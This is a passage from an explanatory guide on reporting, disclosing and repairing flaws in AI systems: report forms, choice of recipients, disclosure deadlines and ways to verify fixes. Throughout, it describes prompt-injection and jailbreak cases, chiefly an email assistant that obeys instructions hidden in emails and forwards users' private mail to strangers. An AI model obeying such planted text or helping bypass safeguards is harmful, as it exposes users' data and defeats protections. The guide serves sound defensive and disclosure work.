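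Most reports failed the first check. Usually the participant had found another example of a known type of failure but had not shown that the model failed systematically. One security engineer began by submitting single prompts that produced harmful answers. The panel decided to pay $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. By the end of the first day it had to stop paying $50 for jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. The engineer was annoyed, but after several conversations with the panel he wrote systematic reports and ended up with $2,350.

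His improvement suggests that people can quickly learn to write good reports, although he had help that most finders don't get. The judges were in the same room and gave individual feedback. The event's software also logged every prompt and answer, which someone working alone would have to do themselves.

The trial also showed why finders should be careful about naming a cause. The organisers had connected a separate filter to OLMo in a way that made jailbreaks easier. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself. Participants could not see this, just as outsiders usually can't see how a commercial product is built. A finder should therefore report what the whole product did and label any explanation as a guess.

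Poor reports can keep good ones from being read. Apple limited how many reports each researcher could submit after receiving many AI-generated reports of flaws that didn't exist. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, the limit stopped an Italian startup from reporting a flaw that could give attackers full control of a Mac. Apple later contacted the startup. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for many companies, now uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates, as Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, so it is sensible to begin a report with what makes the flaw different from known ones.

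### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest had seven. These six show the range:

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
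| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |

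Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. That number may have fallen since, because HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identities in the third quarter of 2026. Anyone who needs anonymity should check the current rules before giving a name.

Nine systems had a way to make reports public, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. But developers seldom seemed to pass reports to competitors, so a finder who wanted to warn a dozen organisations had to complete a dozen different forms. This could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

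### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is meant to replace those separate forms with one report. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC. People who report flaws wanted a short form, but those who receive the reports wanted more detail.

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic? A "yes" to the last question stops the normal process. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types, illustrated here with flaws discussed earlier:

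| | Someone could misuse it | No obvious misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident: Meta's assistant gives away accounts | Real-world incident: a recruitment model has ranked women too low for six months |
| **No known harm** | Vulnerability: an email assistant obeys planted text | Hazard: a car might fail to stop for people in the road |

The form then shows only the fields that fit the type of report. For example, the field for how an attacker could exploit the flaw appears only if misuse is plausible. Six fields are required, though some types may need up to eight, and a finder can fill in as many as 30. Choosing a product brings up links to its usage policies, which helps the finder name the rule that the behaviour breaks.

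The finished report is available as JSON, a text format in which every fact has a label that software can read. A second version, JSON-LD, also records how the facts are related, such as which developer made which model. A recipient's software can convert the report to its own format and sort it.

Automatic sorting depends on correct labels. Longpre and colleagues print a sample report in which a researcher has extracted part of a model through its public interface. The affected system is labeled GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the only models in the description are two older ones, ada and babbage. Software that read only the label would file the report under GPT-3.5-Turbo. The finder should check the labels as carefully as the description.

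In the last step, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the report, such as the developers of the models named in it, and the finder chooses which of them receive it. By default the system does not store reports, so the finder can also download the file and send it personally. Not storing reports also reduces the risk of someone breaking into a central collection of unrepaired flaws.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. The sessions revealed confusing terms and missing options, but the team left the effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination for future research. When the system launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University announced that month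 that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Neither announcement gives the number of reports received. A useful evaluation would need that number and the number of reports that recipients could reproduce.

A more convenient form could also make triage harder. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) that such schemes have to manage a flood of reports, many of them minor, and need the backing of credible organisations. Sending each report to several recipients multiplies the work. If 100 people each send a weak report to 12 organisations, staff at those organisations have 1,200 reports to read in total. A coordinator that checked the 100 reports first would spare the other organisations most of that work.

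A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme and support a national database of AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, describes a programme through which developers disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. If the programme were limited to developers, outsiders who find flaws would still have to report them elsewhere.

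### Choosing who should receive it

A finder should usually start with whoever can repair the flaw, which may mean tracing the model's developer as well as the company that runs the product. Other recipients can do things that these companies cannot or will not do:

| Recipient | When to use it | What it can do | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or deployer | Almost always | Repair the system or restrict its use | May reject the report or fail to warn others |
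| Coordinator, such as CERT/CC | Several companies may share the flaw, or the company doesn't respond | Contact affected companies, assign a CVE number and publish a warning | Mainly handles security flaws |
| Incident database | Harm has occurred and publicity won't help attackers | Keep a record that others can study | Cannot repair anything |
| Public authority | Someone may have broken the law, or people need protection that the company won't provide | Investigate and, in some cases, compel the company to act | Can act only within its legal powers |

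The finder need only report the recipe assistant's fault to the app's maker. The finder should report the email assistant's leak to its provider and also to CERT/CC, because the same planted text may work on other assistants. Once CERT/CC receives a FLARE-AI report through VINCE, its experts decide whether to arrange disclosure with other affected companies. The finder should not put the working attack in a public database before the leak is fixed.

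A report on the biased recruitment model needs different recipients, because CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities and an attacker could not exploit the bias. The researcher could tell both the vendor and the employers who use the tool, then approach an authority that enforces discrimination law. Submitting a report to an incident database, without applicants' personal details, could help other employers recognise the problem.

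When several organisations receive a report, each should know who else has it, or two of them may contact the same vendor with conflicting dates. They don't all need the same version. Under FLARE-AI's design, developers receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only what can be made public.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, generally tells the affected developer about a security vulnerability first (*Responsible Disclosure Policy*, 2026). It may also tell other developers if the flaw is likely to transfer to their systems. It tries to provide reproducible examples but may hold back some attack prompts. This is a good precaution because a developer could block the reported prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The finder can use the withheld prompts to check whether the weakness remains.

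Transluce may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. An individual who fears retaliation could instead send the report to a coordinator and ask it to contact the developer.

### What developers share with each other

Developers can also report flaws privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities such as helping people develop biological weapons.

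The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have exchanged information, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and have used it to improve their systems. This is more sharing than Longpre and colleagues could see from outside. But the exchange is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reached the others. The update also omits how many flaws members shared and how many they fixed as a result.

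The agreement covers only the companies that have signed it, although the Forum plans to try sharing with others, starting with other developers of advanced models. It also focuses on public safety and security, so it is unlikely to cover the recruitment model's bias. A finder should therefore ask the developer whether it will pass the report on, and to whom.

Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum does not replace a report to an authority. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the two. Companies may voluntarily brief each other or a government about a danger that has not yet caused an incident. After an incident, a company reports to the authority within a set period, and information typically goes only in that direction.

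### Child sexual abuse material

If an AI system produces child sexual abuse material, the finder must not collect evidence in the usual way. Running the prompt 20 times could create 20 more illegal images, and attaching one to a report could count as distributing it. Longpre and colleagues say such cases involve strict liability offences, for which a person can be guilty without intending to do wrong. Merely possessing the material may be a crime, even if it is synthetic. The exact rules depend on the country.

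The finder should stop testing and avoid copying, photographing or forwarding anything. They should send the report to the body designated for such material, for example the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom, and follow that body's instructions on what to submit. They should also get legal advice about any material already on their device.

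Few reporting systems warn people about this danger. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems and marked only the AI Incident Database as giving guidance on it, although Google's programme does send researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. Someone might file such a case under "harm to children" or "human rights" and miss a warning attached only to sexual content, so FLARE-AI shows its guidance for all of these categories.

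The developer still needs to learn that its model can produce such material. Child safety experts suggested sending the evidence to the authorities and filing a separate report, without sensitive material, through FLARE-AI. Some wanted that report to contain only fixed fields that name the model and flag the risk, because even a detailed written description could be illegal to distribute. FLARE-AI's designers chose to block these reports entirely. The finder should therefore ask the designated body how to alert the developer before sending it anything.

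## Deciding when to publish and how much to say

If the researcher who found the email assistant's leak publishes it today, the assistant's 200,000 users can switch it off and the provider will have a strong reason to repair it quickly. But anyone who wants to read a stranger's inbox will also know what to try. Waiting gives the provider time to work while fewer attackers know about the leak, but users will keep trusting an assistant that can forward their private messages.

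The usual reasons to delay publication are that a repair is coming and attackers don't yet know of the flaw. Both are weaker if a warning would let people protect themselves. The researcher also has to decide how much to say. A warning can leave out the text of the attack if users only need to know to switch the assistant off.

### The order of events

Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, set out to measure how well coordinated disclosure works. Their model treats each case as six events that can happen in different orders:

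| Event | In the email assistant's case |
|---|---|
| The developer learns of the flaw | The researcher reports the leak |
| A repair is ready | The provider finishes a version that can't forward mail to strangers |
| The repair is in place | Every user has the new version |
| The public learns of the flaw | The researcher publishes a warning |
| Someone publishes a working attack | The text of a planted email appears online |
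| Attackers use the flaw | Strangers receive users' messages |

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* models vulnerability disclosure as six events. These could occur in 720 orders, but only 70 are possible in the model. Some orders are ruled out because a developer can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and nobody can install a repair that doesn't exist. Others are ruled out by the model's assumptions that the developer learns of a flaw immediately after the public does, at the latest, and that publishing a working attack informs the public.

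CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists 12 preferences about which event should come before which:

- The developer should learn of the flaw, have a repair ready and have it in place before the public learns of the flaw, before anyone publishes an attack and before attackers use it. This accounts for nine preferences.
- The public should learn of the flaw before anyone publishes an attack and before attackers use it.
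- If someone is going to publish an attack, this should happen before attackers use the flaw. CERT/CC isn't recommending publication here. Its reasoning is that attackers have a greater advantage when they are already using a method that defenders haven't seen.

A case can turn out well by luck, so CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often each preference would be met if every event that could come next were equally likely. Take the preference for having a repair in place before the public learns of the flaw. The developer has to take three steps first: learn of the flaw, prepare a repair and put it in place. At each step, two other events could spoil the order, because the public could learn of the flaw directly or from a published attack. The developer's step therefore comes first one time in three, and the chance of all three steps coming first is:

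1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 3.7%

By contrast, the developer would learn of the flaw before any attack 75% of the time. CERT/CC measures the skill needed to meet a preference as the negative logarithm of the chance of meeting it. Using natural logarithms, the repair scores −ln(1/27) = 3.30 and the early report only −ln(0.75) = 0.29. A case's total score is the sum of the scores for the preferences it meets.

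The equal chances are a baseline for comparison, not a description of real events. The baseline needs adjusting for hosted AI, because a provider can often deploy a fix as soon as it is ready. This merges two of the three steps and raises the chance of a good result from 1/27 to about 1/9, so the same result would be weaker evidence of skill.

Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) applied the model to a more varied set of real software vulnerabilities and found less skilful disclosure than in earlier data from a single vendor. Flaws that many developers share are probably even harder to handle well. CERT/CC expects the order of events to look more random when vendors act independently.

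### When a repair never comes

Six of the 12 preferences require a repair. If none is possible, most of the score is out of reach:

| Preferences | Maximum score | Possible without a repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer learns of the flaw before the public learns, an attack is published or attackers use it | 1.79 | Yes |
| Repair is ready before these events | 4.28 | No |
| Repair is in place before these events | 6.76 | No |
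| Public learns before a published attack or real attacks, and a published attack precedes real ones | 1.79 | Yes |

The preferences that depend on a repair account for 11.04 of the 14.62 points, or about three-quarters. More importantly, once the finder has told the developer, waiting can't help meet any of the remaining preferences and only makes it more likely that attackers will use the flaw before the public hears about it.

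This doesn't mean the finder should publish everything as soon as the developer replies. The model includes whether attacks happen but not how many people they hurt. It also assumes that publishing a warning doesn't make attacks more likely, though a detailed account of a jailbreak clearly could. And it leaves out how much time passes between events, so a repair scores the same whether it arrives an hour or a month before publication.

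People can often reduce the harm from a flawed AI system before it is repaired. They can stop asking a chatbot for medical advice, and an employer can stop using a biased recruitment model. This weakens CERT/CC's case for repairing before publishing, which rests partly on the assumption that the public can do nothing until a repair is ready. If there is also no attacker who could exploit the flaw, the only strong reason left to delay publication is to let the developer hear first, and a day's notice is enough for that.

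### What economic models add

Economists have studied how a deadline affects a developer's behaviour. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu in which a coordinator sets the deadline and the vendor decides when to release a patch. In the model, the best deadline gives the vendor enough time to prepare a patch but is short enough to make the vendor hurry.

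Some evidence suggests that deadlines make vendors respond faster. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, observed that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Google chose these examples itself, and other things changed over those years, so the deadlines may not explain all of the improvement.

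Landolt and colleagues also summarise research that is less favourable to disclosure. In 2005 Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities substantially improves software. In Choi, Fershtman and Gandal's 2010 model, an update protects only the people who install it, but the announcement helps attackers work out the flaw. In Canann's 2019 model, disclosure makes people better off only if attackers would find flaws easily anyway and enough users install the patch.

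The chance that attackers will find a flaw themselves therefore matters a great deal. In this invented example, it is either 1% or 5% a week:

| Time before publication | Chance of discovery at 1% a week | Chance of discovery at 5% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4% | 20% |
| 60 days | 8% | 36% |
| 90 days | 12% | 48% |

If attackers have a 1% chance of finding the flaw each week, it is probably safe to give a developer the 90 days they need, but at 5% a week, attackers have an almost even chance of finding it before the deadline.

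How often separate finders discover the same flaw is hard to measure, but AI seems to be making it more common in ordinary software. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. The increase may only mean that more people are sending reports, but the duplicates do show that separate finders are discovering the same flaws.

Landolt and colleagues assume that AI makes flaws easy to find, and ask what an AI company should do when its new model could help both attackers and defenders. They treat this decision as a game in which the company can release the model to everyone, give defenders early access, or withhold it from both. Defenders and attackers then race to find, patch or exploit vulnerabilities in one-week rounds.

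A defender has more steps to complete than an attacker, because it has to test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it. A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. With the estimated rates for Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks to find a flaw and build an attack, while a defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. With GPT-4o, the attacker needs about 39 weeks and the defender about 35. Landolt and colleagues say attackers finish first, but their rates imply this only for the three newest of their five models.

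Some of the paper's findings are calculations, while others depend heavily on what went into them:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI lets attackers find flaws cheaply | A premise based on earlier research |
| How often each model completes a step | Estimates by GPT-5.1, playing five security experts who look at benchmark results |
| Users take about 63 days to install a patch | Industry data |
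| What it costs the company to delay a release | A value the researchers chose |
| Early access for defenders reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 | A result of the game |
| Defenders should get the model about 168 days early | A result that depends on the chosen cost of delay |

Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs that varied the estimated rates, so this conclusion is more robust than the 168-day figure. But the game concerns the release of a model, so nobody should use 168 days as a deadline for publishing a flaw. It also assumes that defenders can produce patches, and a head start is worth much less to a developer who cannot repair the flaw.

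### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, the non-profit evaluator, published a disclosure policy in August 2026 that treats AI flaws differently depending on whether secrecy is likely to help. A "security vulnerability" must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- People widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
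- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Telling the developer before publishing is appropriate for most ordinary security flaws in AI systems and for a small minority of failures in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce generally publishes a vulnerability in a publicly available system within 60 days of telling the developer, but it can agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix it.

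Most other problems are "behavioural flaws", which include flattery, deception, hate speech, extremism, the sexual grooming of minors, and harm to users' mental health. There is no set waiting period before disclosing these flaws, and Transluce may publish without giving the developer any notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy helps or harms the public. For example, secrecy may harm the public if a flaw is of little use to criminals but knowing about it could help people choose a safer product.

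The categories are sensible, but a universal jailbreak may not fit neatly into either. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, yet many have no complete fix and so appear to fail the third condition. It would be clearer to decide first whether publication would help attackers and then, separately, whether a fix is possible.

The policy has five exceptions. Besides holding back some attack prompts and giving uncooperative developers no notice, Transluce may:

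- withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help people make chemical or biological weapons
- follow a non-disclosure agreement that it signed to get special access to a system
- remove personal information

The non-disclosure exception could weaken the policy considerably. Evaluators with special access may find flaws that nobody else can, and a non-disclosure agreement could stop them from publishing within 60 days. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its policy in these cases, but outsiders can't tell what it has agreed to withhold. An evaluator should therefore negotiate its right to publish before it starts testing.

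Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. A published policy lets developers know the rules before an evaluation begins and the public check whether the evaluator follows them.

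### Deadlines elsewhere

In November 2026 two of the best-known finders of software flaws announced shorter deadlines. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install a patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets separate deadlines for flaws that the company's models find in other people's software:

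| Finder | Flaws covered | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in public AI systems | 60 days |
| Project Zero | Flaws it finds in other companies' products | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | Flaws Claude finds in other people's software | 90 days, but for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others |

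If a patch comes out, Anthropic publishes earlier but usually waits 30 days before giving full technical details. It may extend a deadline by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, it aims for seven days. Project Zero ignores severity when setting its dates because, it argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, attackers are no more likely to discover a severe flaw than a mild one.

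Both organisations say AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. They also expect patches to arrive faster, but this hasn't happened everywhere. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of patches for only 629, or about 12%. That share should rise, because some of the reports were recent. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers may "burn out and give up". Vendors told Project Zero that strict deadlines could also make them fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones.

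A disclosure deadline may be less firm than it looks. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found ten flaws that Anthropic still had not published after its own 90-day deadline passed. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws that were already overdue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

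These deadlines are a poor guide to flaws in an AI model. When Claude finds a bug in a program, Anthropic can often send the maintainer a suggested patch with the report. It can't do the same for a jailbreak, because the developer may need to retrain and test the model and still find that a new wording gets through. Waiting to publish after a software patch gives users time to install it, but with a hosted model the delay mainly helps other developers whose models share the weakness.

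Anthropic's 30 days also apply when Anthropic finds the flaw itself. But it asks finders in its public bounty to wait for written permission before revealing even that a flaw exists. A company can reasonably want different rules for different flaws, but it also has an interest in giving other developers less time than it allows itself.

Computer hardware may be a closer comparison, since chips are hard to repair once sold. Google allowed 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in processors. A long wait can be justified if developers use it to build protections. If they can't, the difficulty of repairing the flaw is a reason to warn people sooner.

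### Publishing part of a finding

A finder can warn people without publishing a working attack. For the email assistant, the options range from an unreadable record to a complete demonstration:

| What the researcher publishes | What it lets others do | What attackers learn |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the report | Check later that the researcher hasn't changed it | Almost nothing |
| The provider, product and deadline | Ask the provider about the flaw | Where to look |
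| "The assistant can send your messages to strangers" | Switch the assistant off | Which product to attack and what they could gain |
| "It follows instructions hidden in emails" | Test other assistants for the same weakness | The general method |
| The text of a working email | Reproduce the attack exactly | A ready-made attack |

Anthropic's public list of software flaws shows only a hash and a date for each flaw until Anthropic reports it to the maintainer. Anthropic then adds the flaw's status and severity, and reveals the project and type of bug when the disclosure period ends. The hash makes it harder for Anthropic to rewrite a finding later, but users can't tell from it whether they are at risk.

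Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would name the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The Record explains that Project Zero would leave out technical details, demonstration code and anything else that would materially help people find the flaw. Companies that build on the product would learn early that it has a flaw, though not yet what to repair.

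CERT/CC warns that even casually mentioning "interesting things" in a product may prompt others to look for vulnerabilities there. The risk is probably greater with a chatbot, because anyone can try new prompts without studying its code. When the maintainers of the encryption software affected by Heartbleed received a second report of the flaw, they suspected a leak and quickly went public. A finder should have a warning ready in case news of a flaw leaks.

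Withholding the method also has drawbacks. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not a particular attack. Hiding the attack leaves the flaw in place, while publishing the attack can help others design better systems. Outsiders also need details to check the finding. One compromise is to publish the success rate and test procedure but share the working prompts only with the developer and trusted researchers.

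*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends that academics submitting a paper usually give vendors enough time to fix a vulnerability before publication. If telling the vendor would be inappropriate or do more harm, the academics should explain why and describe what else they are doing to reduce the harm.

### Applying the criteria to three flaws

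The email leak best suits a short period of secrecy because the provider can quickly stop the assistant from forwarding mail to new addresses, even if the model still follows planted text. The researcher should report the leak immediately and set a 60-day deadline, but publish earlier if the provider blocks the forwarding before then. If the provider does nothing, the researcher should publish a warning on the deadline that names the product and tells people how to switch it off. The researcher can withhold the emails that trigger the leak while other providers test their assistants.

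If criminals are already using the leak, secrecy no longer protects users from them. The researcher might give the provider a few days to disable the feature, with Anthropic's seven-day target as an upper limit. A warning that names the danger but omits the planted text would let users protect themselves without giving other criminals a ready-made attack.

Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that makes an open-weight model explain how to produce a dangerous poison. The developer can improve the next version but can't recall existing copies, so waiting 60 days to publish won't make them safer. Publishing the prompt would help criminals for as long as the copies exist. The finder should give the details to the developer and to other developers whose models may share the weakness, and tell the public only that the safeguard is unreliable. The exact prompt may have to stay private indefinitely.

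Secrecy matters less if the jailbreak produces only insults, or if criminals already use it. People with the right skills can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so the jailbreak may add little to what they can do. But it could help someone without those skills, and the finder should judge the danger by what such a person could do with the answers.

Finally, imagine a companion chatbot that encourages people with eating disorders to skip meals. No attacker is involved, and users or their families could act on a warning at once. If the chatbot gives this advice to 20 vulnerable people a week, waiting 60 days to publish would allow about 170 more cases of harmful advice. A few days' notice would let the developer check the finding and restrict such conversations, but there is little reason to delay publication until the developer retrains the model.

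The warning should describe the pattern clearly without repeating advice that could hurt readers. An eating disorder charity could help with the wording and suggest where users can find support, because some may rely on the chatbot and have nobody else to talk to. The finder can publish the test results at the same time but should remove details of dangerous diets, which other researchers don't need in order to understand the flaw.

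## Receiving reports, repairing systems and warning those affected

When the provider receives the researcher's report on the email assistant, it has to check the claim, stop the leak and tell the people whose messages may have been exposed. It should also search its logs for earlier attacks on the first day. PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), written for people who maintain software in the programming language PHP, describes a report as a head start and not a breach, which is true only if attackers haven't already found the flaw.

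| Step | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Sends the researcher a case number and a contact |
| Reproduce | Sends the planted email to a test account under the reported conditions |
| Assign | Makes one person responsible for the case |
| Repair or mitigate | Stops the assistant from forwarding mail to strangers |
| Verify | Tests the original attack, new versions of it and ordinary use |
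| Notify | Warns users and the people whose messages leaked |
| Publish | Explains the flaw, the repair and any remaining danger |

The steps can overlap. If the logs show that strangers are already receiving messages, the provider should switch off forwarding before it finishes its investigation and start warning people before the repair is complete.

### Acknowledging, reproducing and assigning a report

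OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days. Reports about a model's behaviour can get a much worse response. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the feedback buttons in Google's chatbot, which provided no receipt, no way to track the report and nowhere to describe the method.

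Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies stay silent because a written record of a danger could help someone sue them. This is speculation, and a few bad experiences don't show how often companies ignore reports. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is working on the flaw, and so is more likely to publish early.

Because the email attack works only about 30% of the time, an analyst should try it at least nine times to have a good chance of seeing it succeed. If every attempt fails, the analyst should ask the researcher what might be different before closing the case.

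Deciding who should handle a report is also difficult. OpenAI's safety and security teams can reroute reports between their two bounty programmes. The email leak needs both security engineers, who can restrict forwarding, and the model's developers, who can try to make it ignore planted text. One person should stay responsible for the whole case, or each team may assume the other is handling it. A report of bias in a recruitment model may belong to neither team, so the company needs to name someone to receive such reports before the first one arrives.

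A decision to leave a flaw unfixed also needs a review date. PHP's maintainers knew for two years about a weakness in how the language handles errors, but they were not immediately concerned and disagreed about how to fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Researchers using OpenAI's tools began examining PHP in July 2026 and found a way to exploit the weakness within two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). An unchanged flaw in an AI system can also become dangerous when a company gives the system new permissions, such as access to users' bank accounts, so the company should review old reports whenever it does this.

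### Choosing a repair

The provider of the email assistant has five main options:

| Repair | In the email assistant | Speed | How it can fail | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Block emails that seem to contain instructions for the assistant | Fast | A new wording gets through | Harmless emails vanish from summaries |
| Product change | Ask the user to approve each forwarded message | Moderate | People approve messages without reading them | An extra step every time |
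| Reduced permissions | Forward mail only to addresses the user has written to before | Fast | Data may leave by another route, such as a draft reply | Users can't forward mail to new contacts |
| Retraining | Teach the model to ignore instructions in emails | Slow | The model still obeys some of them | The model may refuse reasonable requests |
| Withdrawal | Switch the assistant off | Immediate | Messages that have already leaked stay leaked | Everyone loses the service |

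The speeds are only a rough ranking because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, outsiders can't see how quickly developers respond to jailbreaks. Developers and researchers also disagree about how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. Google has argued that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, because a filter can quickly block a known class even if the model behind it remains as likely to comply as before.

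No safeguard inside or around a model gives complete protection. In *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, Parsons (2026) quotes a warning that attackers can bypass refusal training, unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) and separate classifiers. Computer Weekly reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found some kind of bypass for every system it tested, although it also saw great improvement.

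Withdrawing a hosted system is the most reliable way to stop it from doing further harm, but it can be drastic when the flaw is narrow. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that helped with cyberattacks. Withdrawing the email assistant could also hurt a user with poor eyesight who relies on it to read letters. If the provider can remove forwarding and leave the summaries running, it can stop the known leak with much less disruption.

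It is therefore sensible to reduce permissions on the first day, add a filter once it works well enough, and retrain the model later. The provider should keep the restriction after retraining unless tests show that the model is safe without it, because the next model may have the same weakness.

### Checking that the repair works

Suppose the provider retrains the model and sends it the planted email 100 times, and nothing leaks. If the attack still succeeded with probability p, the chance of 100 harmless results in a row would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

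p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3%

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of attempts. (The Wilson interval gives 3.7%, mainly because it allows for error in both directions.) Even a 3% success rate is useful to an attacker who sends many emails, and ruling out lower rates takes many more clean results:

| Rate to rule out | Attempts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
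| 3% or more | 99 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the system saves its first answer and reuses it, 100 attempts amount to one.

Even after 2,995 clean results with the same email, the repair may still fail on other emails. For example, the researcher might translate the planted instruction into French and find that it works 12 times in 20. Testing many wordings is better, but the 3% limit then applies only to wordings like those in the test, and an attacker will look for ones that differ. Someone other than the people who built the repair should therefore write the new attacks. The researcher may have kept back some working prompts for this purpose. Developers can also bring in government testers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with AISI and its US counterpart, both of which had access to non-public details of the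 companies' safeguards.

A restriction in ordinary code is much easier to verify. If the provider's mail server blocks forwarding to new addresses, an attacker may still fool the model, but the message won't leave by that route. The provider has to check that the server always applies the rule and that the assistant has no other way to send data out, but neither check requires estimating how often the model follows planted text.

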